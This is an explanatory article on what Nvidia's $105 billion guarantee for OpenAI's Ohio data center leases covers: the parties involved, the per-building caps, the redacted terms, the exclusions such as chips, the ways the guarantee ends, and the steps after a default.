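# What Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data center lease covers

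## The Ohio lease, the companies involved and the documents

In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer of data centers and power plants, will build and own the campus, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, will lease it for 20 years. If OpenAI defaults on a finished site and the owner cannot recover an agreed value by leasing it to someone else or selling it, Nvidia will pay the difference up to a cap, plus certain lease and power payments that fall due after the default. Nvidia did not promise to pay OpenAI's rent for 20 years. It owes nothing today, because each guarantee generally takes effect only when its lease begins, and the first buildings should open in 2028.

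State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* and The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* describe the same deal differently. The Next Web's headline is closer to correct but slightly oversimplified, because the guarantee also covers "defined portions of lease and power payments", according to the quarterly report filed on August 26 (Nvidia, 2026).

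### Who owes what to whom

SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers, according to Nvidia's August 17 press release announcing the deal (Nvidia, 2026). SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, owns most of SB Energy, and OpenAI also has a stake. Rooprai and Bautzer reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, that OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1 billion in the company some months earlier. Nvidia is now adding $1.5 billion. OpenAI, the tenant, and Nvidia, the guarantor, will therefore each own part of the landlord's parent company.

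SB Energy and OpenAI both act through affiliates. The landlord in the contract is a Delaware limited liability company whose name is left blank. The tenant is an OpenAI affiliate, and its parent company, called the tenant parent, guarantees everything the tenant owes. Nvidia redacted both names. Its quarterly report identifies the customer as an affiliate of OpenAI Group PBC, but the filing does not show whether the tenant parent is OpenAI Group PBC or a company below it, which would matter a good deal if the tenant failed. The guarantor on Nvidia's side is NVIDIA Corporation, the listed parent, rather than a subsidiary with limited assets.

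Nvidia is also the site's supplier. In exchange for the guarantee, the site will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an essay published on the day of the announcement, Nvidia estimates that filling the first phase with one generation of its systems would bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. It expects several generations over 20 years. These forecasts come from the company selling the hardware, but they explain why a chipmaker would take on real estate risk.

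In August, SB Energy had not yet chosen the lenders. People familiar with the matter told Rooprai and Bautzer that the owners would first decide the amount of equity, which might come from a stock market listing of SB Energy and from SoftBank directly. Debt would follow, probably as project finance (loans repaid from the project's own income) and possibly as publicly traded bonds.

The main obligations run as follows.

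| Who owes | To whom | What |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant | Landlord | Rent and power costs under the lease |
| Tenant parent | Landlord | All of the tenant's obligations, if the tenant does not meet them |
| SB Energy's companies | Lenders | Interest and principal on the construction debt |
| Nvidia | Landlord | A capped shortfall, and certain lease and power payments, after a default |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | Repayment of whatever Nvidia pays out |

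The last line comes from State of AI and The Next Web, which both reported that OpenAI had agreed to repay Nvidia. That promise is worth least when Nvidia would need it, because Nvidia pays only after OpenAI has become insolvent or stopped paying.

### Why the tenant needed someone behind it

A developer on this scale borrows heavily to put up a building and repays the loan from the rent. The lender therefore looks beyond the developer and assesses how likely the tenant is to keep paying rent for the length of the loan. Rating agencies grade companies on this kind of risk, and a developer whose tenant has one of the higher grades, called "investment grade", can borrow cheaply. If the tenant is unrated, the lender charges more, asks for more equity, or declines. The building itself protects the lender only partly, because a data center in southern Ohio has few other uses. If the tenant leaves,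 the building is worth what the next AI company will pay for it, quite possibly when AI companies are short of money.

OpenAI is one of these difficult tenants. In its essay, Nvidia argued that the leading AI laboratories have strong demand and fast-growing revenue but lack the long contracts and investment-grade financing to secure sites on their own. Nvidia sells to these laboratories, so it has reason to describe them as young rather than weak. But the contract terms are consistent with its explanation. The landlord agreed to the lease only if Nvidia signed the guaranty, and the guaranty ends early if the tenant or its parent reaches a certain credit rating, which Nvidia redacted.

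Third parties can stand behind a lease in several ways. The simplest is to promise the rent: if the tenant misses a payment, the guarantor makes it. Nvidia gave a residual value guaranty, which is a promise to pay the shortfall if an asset brings in less than an agreed value. Take some invented numbers. A guarantor promises that a building will be worth at least $10 billion in its sixth year. The tenant fails that year, and the landlord finds a replacement whose lease is worth $7 billion. The guarantor owes $3 billion. If the replacement's lease had been worth $10 billion or more, the guarantor would have owed nothing, even though the first tenant had walked away from 14 years of rent. (Nvidia's actual formula is redacted and is surely more complicated than this.)

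For a lender, such a promise sets a minimum on what the landlord can recover, and the reliability of that minimum depends on Nvidia, not OpenAI. Nvidia earned $59.7 billion in the quarter that ended on July 26. The landlord may show the guaranty to financing sources that have agreed to keep it confidential, and to rating agencies even without such an agreement.

### The campus

The site is on and around the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a decommissioned uranium enrichment facility, and includes both private and federal land. Nvidia's documents give its location as Pike County, Portsmouth or Piketon, but all three names refer to the same campus.

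Some reports also describe a 10-gigawatt campus and others an 8-gigawatt one, probably because some count the planned power generation and others the power for the computers. Nvidia counts in IT-gigawatts, which measure the power available to the computers themselves, excluding cooling and other overhead. The full plan is for 8 IT-gigawatts. To supply them, SB Energy and SoftBank intend to build at least 10 gigawatts of new generation and to invest at least $4.2 billion in the regional grid with AEP Ohio, the local utility. Rooprai and Bautzer equate one gigawatt with the average demand of roughly 750,000 American homes, so 8 gigawatts would match the demand of about six million.

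OpenAI is to be the customer for all 8 IT-gigawatts, but Nvidia's guarantee supports only the first 4.25. Nvidia also has an option, at its sole discretion, to support the remaining 3.75 or so, more than 45% of the planned campus, as the site grows.

SB Energy will build the guaranteed part in nine phases. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) and the Reuters report, the first 800 megawatts are due in or by 2028. In its quarterly report, Nvidia gave fiscal year 2029 for the first phase, which is consistent with those reports because that fiscal year begins at the end of January 2028. Nvidia expects the rest of the 4.25 IT-gigawatts to enter service by 2030.

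The lease is a set of leases. Each phase has its own 20-year term, so the terms should end between about 2048 and 2050. One early account, SentiSense's *Nvidia Pledges Over $100B to Back OpenAI's Massive Ohio AI Data Center*, lists the term as 20 years in its summary but ten in its text. Ten appears to be a mistake, since the term is 20 years in both the press release and the quarterly report, and the form of guaranty ends no later than 20 years after the lease commences.

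### From $250 billion to $105 billion

On July 27, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia was discussing a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt campus, with another $350 billion of financing for the chips. Critics called the structure circular because Nvidia would be propping up a customer for its own products. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell in July and that investors worried such deals create artificial demand for chips. By August 14, the reported figure was "less than $120 billion", and on August 17 Nvidia announced the deal at $105 billion.

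Most of the $145 billion reduction seems to come from Nvidia guaranteeing less of the campus, although the order of events also fits Nvidia giving in to its shareholders and cutting its risk. Constantin's July figure of $250 billion was for the whole campus. If that meant 8 IT-gigawatts, it comes to about $31 billion per IT-gigawatt, or about $133 billion for the first 4.25. The agreed cap is just under $25 billion per IT-gigawatt. By this rough estimate, about $117 billion of the reduction comes from leaving out the rest of the campus, which Nvidia can still choose to guarantee later, and only about $28 billion comes from a lower cap on the same capacity. The exact split is uncertain because the July figure came from unfinished talks.

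The Next Web argued that the size of the cut mattered less than a change in what was guaranteed. By its account, the July proposal covered what OpenAI owed, while the August guarantee covers what the buildings are worth. That change would be a real concession to Nvidia, because a guarantor of debt can have to pay all of it, while Nvidia gets credit for whatever a replacement tenant or a buyer will pay. It is unclear whether the terms changed this much between July and August. Nvidia has not published a July draft, and reporters may have learned the amount of the guarantee before they learned how it was structured.

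### What a reader can check

Nvidia released three documents on August 17: a Form 8-K, a press release and an essay that Jensen Huang, then chief executive, also posted under his own name. (Huang has since resigned, as Wheatley (2026) reported in November in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*.) The Form 8-K, which is the document with legal weight, is the notice that a listed American company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after a significant event. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, signed it, and State of AI noted that it came under Item 2.03, which covers new debts and off-balance-sheet obligations. The $105 billion figure appears only in this filing. In the press release and the essay, both written for the public, Nvidia disclosed that it was providing "credit support" but not how much.

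The fourth document, a "Form of Residual Value Guaranty," is the most useful. Nvidia filed it as an exhibit to its August 26 quarterly report (Form 10-Q). It is the closest public document to the contract itself, and it is more reliable than press accounts where they differ.

The published guaranty is only a template, with the date, the landlord's name and the signature lines left blank. Nvidia stated in the 10-Q that it entered into the guarantees in August, so signed versions exist, but outsiders cannot check whether they all match the template. Nvidia also redacted many passages on the ground that they are not material and that it treats them as confidential. The redactions cover much of what an analyst would most want, including the formula for the covered loss amount (the sum Nvidia owes the landlord after a default), the discount rate, the deadlines Nvidia must meet and the detailed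 terms of most of its options after OpenAI defaults. Nvidia left out all the schedules, including the one that sets, for each point in time, the guaranteed minimum value used to measure the shortfall. The public therefore knows the ceiling on all the guaranties together, but not the cap on any single one in a given year.

The form caps Nvidia's liability "except as set forth in Section 1(b)(ii)". Section 1(b) defines the covered loss amount, but Nvidia redacted everything in it after the opening words, so outsiders cannot read this exception to the cap on an individual guaranty. The exception may be minor, and Nvidia still reports $105 billion as its maximum gross exposure under all the guaranties.

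Nvidia also left out of the filing the lease (which contains the rent), the tenant parent's guarantee, and the agreements for electricity and transmission. It gave its guaranty in return for promises in a separate letter agreement, which is also missing from the filing, and the name of the other party to that letter is redacted. Neither Nvidia nor the landlord may publish the terms without the other's consent unless the law or the SEC's rules require it, and this restriction lasts for seven years after the guaranty ends.

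## What the $105 billion covers and what it leaves out

Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults. Its main payment depends on a shortfall in value, and the agreed value includes power and transmission costs as well as the building. Nvidia has also agreed to cover some of the bills that fall due after a default. The Next Web's summary of the deal as a guarantee of what the buildings are worth, not of what OpenAI owes, is therefore about half right.

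### Buildings or OpenAI

The Next Web compared the structure to a car lease, in which someone usually bears the risk that the car will be worth less than expected when it is returned, even if the driver made every payment. Nvidia does not bear the equivalent risk for the Ohio buildings. Each guaranty expires 20 years after its lease begins, so if OpenAI pays rent to the end and the buildings are worthless by then, the landlord bears the loss. Even if demand for data centers collapsed in 2035, Nvidia would owe nothing as long as OpenAI kept paying.

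Nvidia pays only after a trigger event, which means that OpenAI has become insolvent or has missed a payment and not made it up, and that the landlord may end the lease and intends to. Even then, Nvidia would owe little unless the buildings had also lost value. The two would probably happen together, since whatever ruined OpenAI might also reduce what other AI companies would pay for the space, so backing the buildings is closer to backing OpenAI than it sounds.

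Other terms also depend on OpenAI more than on the buildings. The guarantee ends if OpenAI reaches a satisfactory credit rating, which would not make the buildings worth more to anyone else. Nvidia stated in its quarterly report that its exposure declines as OpenAI makes lease payments.

Nvidia's descriptions of the guarantee differ slightly. In its August 17 essay, Nvidia listed portions of the lease and power payments along with "a specified residual-value commitment". In its quarterly report nine days later, it mentioned only the payments. The omission is probably loose drafting, because the contract attached to that report is called a residual value guaranty. It is also possible that the "defined portions" describe how the parties calculated the guaranteed value, by adding up some of the payments OpenAI is due to make.

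More accurately, Nvidia guarantees a minimum value for each finished site if OpenAI defaults, plus some of the bills that come due afterward.

### How the contract defines the payment

The calculation starts from the guaranteed minimum value, which the form of guaranty that Nvidia filed sets out in Schedule II, a part withheld from the filing. The form uses the value in force when Nvidia pays, not when OpenAI defaulted. If the scheduled values fall steadily, a payment made a year after the default is calculated from a lower value than one made at the time of default.

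The parties based the "value" on costs, not an appraisal, and acknowledged in the contract that it consists of "data center, power, and transmission related costs". The power and transmission costs reflect two commitments by a company on the landlord's side, which the contract calls the Power Affiliate. It will buy retail electricity for the site under a long-term agreement and commit to the grid company to see certain network upgrades through. Those commitments would presumably remain if OpenAI left, so a landlord with a guarantee covering only the building could find a new tenant at a good rent and still lose money on the electricity.

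Nvidia redacted the formula for the covered loss amount, except for a rule that a negative result counts as zero. The formula must be roughly the guaranteed minimum value minus whatever the landlord recovers, but the result depends heavily on how the parties measure the recovery.

Nvidia left in the definitions of several terms that appear nowhere else in the public text, so they presumably belong to the redacted formula or to the redacted terms for reletting and selling. One is "Capital Proceeds", the cash the landlord receives from a sale, less documented transaction costs up to a redacted percentage. The loss after a sale therefore probably depends on the sale price rather than an appraisal. Another is the discount rate, also redacted, which would convert a replacement tenant's future rent into a present value. A higher rate would make a new lease worth less today and increase what Nvidia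 has to pay.

The contract also defines the landlord's annual rate of return on its own money after it has paid its lenders, so the landlord's profit must play some role in the hidden terms. Those terms could require Nvidia to make up any shortfall below a minimum return, or they could limit how much the landlord can earn at Nvidia's expense, but the public text does not show which.

Project agreement costs are bills under the "project agreements", which are the lease, the electricity purchase agreement and the transmission agreement. Nvidia redacted the list of costs but left in the condition that they be "due and payable under the Lease". OpenAI's failure to pay them counts as a monetary default under the contract, so the list very likely includes the rent.

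The liability cap is the most that Nvidia can owe under one guaranty at a given time. It also comes from Schedule II. Nvidia redacted even the name of the figure that sets the cap, but it is probably equal or close to the guaranteed minimum value, because the definition of that value includes the $105 billion limit on liability.

The cap can fall faster than scheduled. The landlord has to seek payment from the tenant's parent and from any insurance the tenant holds against business interruption and lost rent. Each dollar it recovers lowers Nvidia's cap by a dollar. The clause applies to sums "awarded to or collected by" the landlord, so on a literal reading, a court award against a bankrupt parent would reduce the cap even if nobody paid it. A court might not accept that reading, but a lender would want the point settled before relying on the full amount. Nvidia completely redacted a further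 reduction to the cap.

### How the $105 billion limit works

Nvidia provides a separate guaranty for each lease to the landlord company that owns the building, with a combined limit of $105 billion. In its quarterly report, Nvidia refers to both nine phases and nine data centers, so each phase appears to be one building. Split equally, the limit would be about $11.7 billion per building.

The split is probably unequal. An average phase would have about 470 megawatts, but Bloomberg reported that the first 800 megawatts are due by 2028. Either the first phase is larger than the others or those 800 megawatts cover more than one phase.

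The $105 billion is the sum of the caps on nine separate guaranties, one for each building. Nothing in the public text lets a landlord apply the unused part of one building's cap to a loss on another. If OpenAI stopped paying on one lease and the building turned out to be worth far less than its guaranteed minimum value, the landlord could claim only up to that building's cap. For a lender to one building, the relevant limit is therefore that building's cap.

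It is less clear that every dollar Nvidia pays counts toward the limit, mainly because of the treatment of project agreement costs. Nvidia generally owes none of these costs before a trigger event. During a further period, whose definition Nvidia redacted, the landlord must cover them from OpenAI's security deposit, a reserve account for debt payments, or its own funds. After that, the landlord must still empty the deposit and the reserve account before asking Nvidia for money.

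When Nvidia does pay such costs, some reduce its liability cap and others do not. Nvidia redacted how far the first group reduces the cap, as well as the words that determine which costs belong to the second. The clause that sets the cap is also partly redacted. It limits Nvidia's liability to the scheduled figure "plus any" item whose name is blacked out.

In a hypothetical case, a building's cap is $10 billion, Nvidia pays $300 million in costs after a default, and the covered loss amount later reaches the cap. Nvidia pays $10 billion in total if the $300 million reduces the cap dollar for dollar, and $10.3 billion if it does not.

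Under the wording of the individual guaranty, it seems possible that Nvidia could pay more than $105 billion in total. But Nvidia's reported maximum exposure of $105 billion would be misleading if a large class of payments fell outside it. The most likely explanation is that the extra costs run for a short period and are small compared with the caps, or that the parties left room for them in Schedule II. The $105 billion is best treated as a reliable guide to the size of the commitment, though it may not be exact.

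The limit applies to the guaranties in place when cover begins. It can change, because the parties agreed to adjust the total guaranteed value if Nvidia later signs more guaranties.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The largest exclusion is the computers. Nvidia is supporting land, power and shell, meaning the site, its electricity supply and the building. Nvidia estimates that one generation of its systems on the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts would include about 1.5 million GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing). It expects $150 billion to $200 billion from those systems, or $35 billion to $47 billion per IT-gigawatt. That is 1.4 to 1.9 times the guarantee's cap of about $24.7 billion per IT-gigawatt, and each later generation would add to the bill. A lender who finances the first set of chips has no claim under this guarantee if OpenAI fails.

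Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in the quarter that ended in July. At that margin, one generation of systems would earn it a gross profit of roughly $113 billion to $150 billion, more than the maximum it expects to owe on the guarantee. But not all of that profit would be due to the guarantee. Nvidia reported that its systems were in short supply, so for now it could sell many of the same chips to other customers.

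Nvidia also stressed that it is not guaranteeing the full cost of the site. This is true if the site includes the computers, but the cap still looks large compared with the cost of the buildings. According to an automated summary of SB Energy's November 19 registration filing, in Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), the company estimated capital spending of about $173 billion on data centers, for contracted capacity of 8.8 IT-gigawatts. At that average of just under $20 billion per IT-gigawatt, the guaranteed part of the Ohio campus would cost about $84 billion, which is about $21 billion less than the cap. Power and transmission costs, interest during construction, or a return for the developer could account for the difference. The average also includes two smaller campuses in Texas, whose costs may differ.

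Nvidia's guarantee goes to the landlords of the data centers, so lenders to the gas plant get no direct claim on Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026) put the plant at $33 billion and described it as a project of SB Energy and OpenAI. But SB Energy's prospectus, as quoted in Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy’s IPO filing* (2026), names a SoftBank affiliate as the developer, which had not yet financed the plant at the time. SB Energy does not expect to own or operate it. The power costs included in the guaranteed minimum value are more likely to be payments for electricity than the cost of building the plant.

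Most of the rent may also be outside the guarantee. Latitude Media reported that SB Energy expects $430 billion from its data center contracts. If the Ohio leases are typical, the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts would account for about $208 billion of that, roughly twice Nvidia's cap. This comparison is rough because it sets 20 years of future payments against an amount Nvidia might have to pay early in the term.

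OpenAI will have other obligations under its leases, such as maintaining the premises or following the landlord's rules. Breaking one of these is not a trigger event while OpenAI is solvent and paying. Nvidia may fix the breach but does not have to. Nvidia is also not liable for terms that result from changes to the project agreements made without its written consent. This protects it if the landlord and tenant agree on a higher rent after the guaranty is signed.

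The guarantee does not cover the Texas campuses that SB Energy is building for OpenAI. It is also separate from Nvidia's investment in SB Energy, which Quartr put at $3 billion, including a second $1.5 billion. The covered loss amount is not payable on a building that has not yet met the contract's ready-for-service test, a limit that matters most to lenders during construction.

### Who will pay for the chips

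According to Quartr, SB Energy supplies the data center up to and including the racks, and its customers provide the servers and semiconductors. OpenAI must therefore pay for the computers separately from the lease, and little public information exists on how it will do so for Ohio.

In its quarterly results in August, Nvidia announced "independent compute financing platforms" meant to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. The plan was broader and looser than the $350 billion of chip financing that Constantin had reported in July. Nvidia named six partners: Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The agreements were memorandums of understanding, and Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that they might not lead to final agreements. It described the platforms as serving its customers and partners in general, not Ohio in particular.

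The financing firms would assess the risks and provide the money themselves, but Nvidia kept the right to offer "limited residual-value support" for part of a project. If it did this for OpenAI's chips in Ohio, it would be guaranteeing the value of the computers as well as the site, and that exposure would be on top of the $105 billion. Chips are also riskier to guarantee than buildings, because newer chips can make them obsolete within a few years.

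The contract also has detailed rules for equipment at the site that Nvidia or an affiliate owns. Nvidia may enter the premises to inspect, repossess, remove or sell this equipment, and the landlord gives up any claim to it. OpenAI must reimburse Nvidia for any loss or damage unless Nvidia's own people were at fault. These rules suggest that the parties may have considered having Nvidia rent chips to OpenAI instead of selling them. The rules could also be for something minor, like test equipment, and Nvidia redacted the end of the contract's definition of the equipment.

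Supplier credit seems less likely. Nvidia gives some buyers between 90 days and a year to pay, but it said these terms are for investment-grade customers, which probably rules out OpenAI for now. Nvidia is also a major investor in OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE, so some of the money for the chips could come indirectly from Nvidia.

### When the guarantee starts, grows and shrinks

Each guarantee generally starts with its lease, but the contract has an exception, which Nvidia redacted. As of SB Energy's November filing, the Ohio campus was under contract but not under construction, according to Quartr, and the company had no operating data centers. No lease on a finished Ohio building could have started by then.

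Nvidia's exposure should grow in steps as the nine phases open between 2028 and 2030. If construction runs late, the guarantee starts late too.

Each guarantee then shrinks over its 20-year lease. The first buildings will be partway through their schedules when the last ones open, so the total in force at any one time may never quite reach $105 billion unless Schedule II holds the early caps flat for a couple of years. The total should peak around 2030 and reach zero by about 2050.

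How fast the cap falls is the most important missing detail about timing. If it fell by the same amount every year, half would remain after ten years. If it fell like the balance of a mortgage, where early payments are mostly interest, well over half would remain by then. Nvidia's statement that its exposure falls as OpenAI pays the rent is consistent with either schedule.

### How the guarantee can end

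The Next Web reported three ways the guarantee can end: OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating, OpenAI ends a lease on its own terms, or 20 years pass. The contract lists nine, three of which Nvidia redacted.

| What ends a guaranty | What is not public |
| --- | --- |
| The tenant ends the lease in accordance with its terms | The lease, and so when the tenant may do this |
| The tenant, the tenant parent or Nvidia pays the covered loss amount in full | The formula for the amount |
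| The tenant or its parent provides a bank guarantee, letter of credit or surety bond | The rating required of the issuer, and other conditions |
| The tenant or its parent reaches a certain credit rating | The rating |
| A replacement tenant, or a company that guarantees its obligations, reaches a certain credit rating | The rating |
| Three further events | Everything |
| Twenty years pass from the start of the lease | Nothing |

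Nvidia's obligation under the guaranty can also end in a few other ways. If the landlord decides that finishing a building no longer makes economic sense, it and Nvidia can agree to drop the project, which ends the guaranty. If Nvidia takes over the lease after a default, it no longer owes a covered loss amount but becomes responsible for the lease.

An early termination right could be a serious weakness for lenders. If the lease lets OpenAI leave early and it does, the landlord loses both its tenant and its guarantor, and Nvidia pays nothing. Leases for purpose-built data centers tend to make leaving early difficult or expensive for the tenant. Lenders will be able to check the terms of this lease, which is not public.

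OpenAI could replace Nvidia's guarantee before it has a good credit rating of its own by providing a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if its customer does not), a bank guarantee, or an insurer's bond. The unredacted text does not show whether the substitute must be as large as the remaining cap on Nvidia's guarantee, though a landlord would be unwise to accept less.

The guarantee ends automatically once OpenAI or the tenant parent achieves a specified credit rating, the condition for ending it that Nvidia emphasized. The rating is redacted but is probably investment grade, given Nvidia's stated reason for helping AI laboratories. Nothing in the public text restores the guarantee if the rating later falls. Unless a redacted clause deals with this, the guarantee does not protect lenders if OpenAI fails after achieving the rating. For example, OpenAI could qualify in 2031, lose the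 rating in 2034 and default in 2036, and the landlord would have no claim on Nvidia.

In the report it filed on August 26, Nvidia said the guarantees would end if OpenAI later received a satisfactory rating. If that happened before 2028, the guarantees could end before Nvidia was ever exposed to a loss.

Nvidia might keep much of what it got in return even if the guaranty ends early. The contract requires the site to use Nvidia's designs for AI hardware for at least 20 years from the start of the lease, and it states no exception for early termination. But this promise is in the guaranty itself, and it is unclear how much of the guaranty would survive termination. The sentence after the promise, which Nvidia redacted, may address this, as may the separate letter agreement. If the exclusivity survives, a quick improvement in OpenAI's credit would be excellent for Nvidia, leaving it with two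 decades of exclusive access to the site and no remaining liability.

### The option on the rest of the campus

Nvidia's option covers the 3.75 IT-gigawatts left over from the first part of the campus. Some documents give 3.78 or "approximately 3.8", which appear to be the same capacity rounded differently. Nvidia can add its support in phases, so it does not have to decide on the whole amount at once.

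If Nvidia declines, OpenAI has to find another guarantor, SiliconANGLE reported, citing SB Energy's prospectus. The landlord evidently does not want to build the second half on OpenAI's credit alone. This makes the option less valuable to OpenAI, which cannot make Nvidia continue. Nvidia is most likely to refuse if OpenAI's finances have worsened, which is also when another guarantor would be hardest to find.

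Nvidia has a commercial reason to extend the Ohio arrangement to the second half. In its essay, Nvidia counted about 12 gigawatts of its systems in OpenAI's existing and planned commitments, rising to about 16 with the extension. The exclusivity clause in each guaranty applies only to the building leased under it, so a different guarantor for the second half, especially a rival chipmaker, might ask for different chips there.

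The price of the option is unknown. At the same rate per IT-gigawatt as the first part, supporting the rest would add about $93 billion, for a total of roughly $198 billion. Nvidia had not used the option, according to its August report and SB Energy's prospectus from the start of September. If Nvidia uses it, the maximum exposure in its quarterly reports should rise above $105 billion.

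## What happens, step by step, if OpenAI stops paying

If OpenAI misses a payment on one of the Ohio buildings, the landlord must first notify Nvidia, which may pay the bill but does not yet owe the landlord anything. If nobody pays and the landlord wants to end the lease, Nvidia checks the claim and chooses one of five responses, which range from taking over the lease to letting it end. Only three of the five can lead to a covered loss amount, the payment that makes up the landlord's shortfall.

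Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The steps come from the form of guaranty that Nvidia filed in August. Parts of the document are redacted, but the order of the steps is mostly clear.

### Notice and the chance to cure

The landlord must promptly tell Nvidia in writing about any default by the tenant. Until it does, it may not try to end the lease over that default. It must also stop its affiliate, which buys the site's electricity, from ending the power and transmission agreements.

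Nvidia then has the right, but no duty, to cure the default, which means fixing it on the tenant's behalf. If Nvidia pays, the landlord must treat the payment as the tenant's. The deadlines for curing a default are in section 14 of the unpublished lease. If the landlord notifies Nvidia later than the tenant, Nvidia gets one extra day for each day of delay.

Curing a missed payment, by paying the rent itself, makes most sense for Nvidia when OpenAI's trouble looks temporary. If a funding round closed six weeks late, for example, Nvidia could cover the rent and keep its customer. No trigger event would occur, because a missed payment becomes a "monetary default" only after Nvidia's own cure period ends. Nothing in the public text limits how often Nvidia can do this. It is unclear whether these payments would reduce the cap on what Nvidia could owe later.

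Nvidia's right to cure is probably useful mainly if the tenant misses a payment. If the tenant were insolvent, paying a bill would not help much, because the tenant would still be insolvent afterward.

A missed payment could affect just one building. OpenAI signed 17 separate leases for about 8 gigawatts at the campus, according to 李's *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*, a Chinese-language article based on a draft of SB Energy's prospectus. If nine of those leases match the nine phases that Nvidia guarantees, the other eight cover the rest of the campus. Each guaranty refers to defaults under its own lease. The leases may include cross-default clauses, which would make a missed payment under one lease a default under the others, but outsiders cannot check whether they do. An insolvency would more likely affect all the leases at once, especially if the same OpenAI affiliate signed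 them all.

### When a default becomes a trigger event

A trigger event requires a monetary default or an "insolvency default". The landlord must also have the right to end the lease and must "actually" intend to end it. The lease defines "insolvency default", so it is unclear whether the tenant itself must be insolvent or whether its parent's failure would count.

OpenAI's bankruptcy alone would therefore not trigger a payment from Nvidia. A company in financial trouble might keep paying for its newest and most useful buildings, and the landlord might want to keep it as a tenant. Nvidia would then owe no covered loss amount on those buildings.

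The landlord can also wait to see whether OpenAI recovers before claiming on the guarantee. But waiting could be expensive, since the rent would remain unpaid and the amount Nvidia guarantees should fall over the term.

The landlord sends Nvidia a "default trigger notice". It does not have to end the lease or send the tenant a termination notice first, probably because Nvidia could not take over a lease that no longer existed.

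The landlord may not exercise "any remedy" against the tenant before it sends that notice. The parties probably wanted to keep the landlord from acting alone after a serious default. Read literally, though, the clause would also prevent the landlord from suing for a month's late rent unless it was ready to end the lease.

### The verification period

Once Nvidia receives the notice, it has a verification period to check that a trigger event occurred. The landlord must answer Nvidia's reasonable requests for information and documents. Nvidia redacted the length of the period, which could be anything from a few days to several months.

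The check could matter if OpenAI withheld money because of a dispute. SB Energy plans to earn revenue from "service level agreements" as well as leases, according to its filing text in Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*. Such agreements usually set standards for things like power reliability. If OpenAI refused to pay because it thought the landlord had broken one, Nvidia would want to know whether the money was due.

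Nvidia must make certain payments during the verification period. It redacted what they are for, but they are probably the rent and power bills that fall due in those weeks. The contract makes these payments a condition of the verification period, so if Nvidia did not pay, it might lose its time to check the claim and perhaps its choice of how to respond.

Nvidia must choose its response before the verification period ends. Until it chooses, the landlord may not end the lease, the power agreement or the transmission agreement, as long as Nvidia meets its deadlines. Any agreement with a landlord's lender that holds a claim on the building must preserve Nvidia's rights under the guaranty, so a lender that seized the building would presumably have to let Nvidia choose too.

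The public text has no special procedure for resolving disagreements over whether a trigger event occurred. Lawsuits over the guaranty generally go to courts in New York City, without a jury, but Nvidia redacted an exception to that rule, which may send some disputes to an arbitrator or technical expert.

### Nvidia's five choices

Under the contract, Nvidia owes no covered loss amount if it takes over the lease or postpones its choice. The contract makes no such exception for the other responses, so those are presumably the ones that can lead to a payment.

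| Nvidia's choice | Can a covered loss amount fall due? | What is public about the terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take over the lease | No | Nvidia, or a company it names, becomes the tenant |
| Have the landlord relet the building | Yes, if there is a shortfall | The landlord must make "commercially reasonable efforts" |
| Have the landlord market the building for sale | Yes, if there is a shortfall | Only that Nvidia can require it |
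| Let the lease end | Yes, if there is a shortfall | Only that Nvidia can allow it |
| Postpone the choice | Not during the postponement | It can last up to a year, and Nvidia must pay certain costs |

The contract has a subsection on each of the first four choices, but Nvidia redacted the substance of all four. It also redacted a clause that overrides parts of the list. That clause may concern postponement, because another part of the contract refers to it in that context.

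#### Taking over the lease

Nvidia would have most reason to take over the lease if it already had a user for the building. The site is designed for Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia sells to nearly every company that might want the space. In August, chief financial officer Colette Kress called Nvidia's platform "fungible and durable", meaning another customer could use it if a partner's plans changed (Fortune, 2026).

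Nvidia already takes on data center leases to pass them to others. In its August report, it listed $20 billion of commitments under leases of about fifteen years that have not yet started and that it expects to reassign to third parties. Taking over the Ohio lease would be similar, except that it would happen after OpenAI, the intended customer, had stopped paying.

If Nvidia took over a lease, it would owe the rent whether or not it found a user for the building. The guarantee is capped, but a tenant normally owes everything due under its lease, and 20 years of rent on these buildings may be about twice the cap. If Nvidia took over early in the term and the building stayed empty, it could lose more than it would have by paying the covered loss amount. The redacted terms may reduce this risk, for example by letting Nvidia leave early.

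Taking over the lease would not by itself give Nvidia the computers inside the data center. A new user would have to buy or rent those machines, or install its own after their owner removed them.

Nvidia can name another company as the new tenant. If it named a cloud company that buys its chips, the result would be much like reletting, except that Nvidia would choose the tenant. Nvidia might also prefer to name a subsidiary with few assets, to limit its own risk. The landlord would be unlikely to accept that without a guarantee from a financially stronger company, so the undisclosed terms probably require one.

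Nvidia's duty to pay a shortfall is satisfied only when the lease transfer is complete, so the landlord should keep its claim if the takeover falls through.

#### Reletting the building

Leasing the data center to another company lets Nvidia reduce the shortfall without becoming a tenant itself. Each dollar of the new lease's value should reduce what Nvidia owes, and Nvidia could sell chips to the new tenant. Jensen Huang argued in August that cloud companies, businesses, AI labs and startups that use Nvidia's systems could take over the capacity, The State of AI reported.

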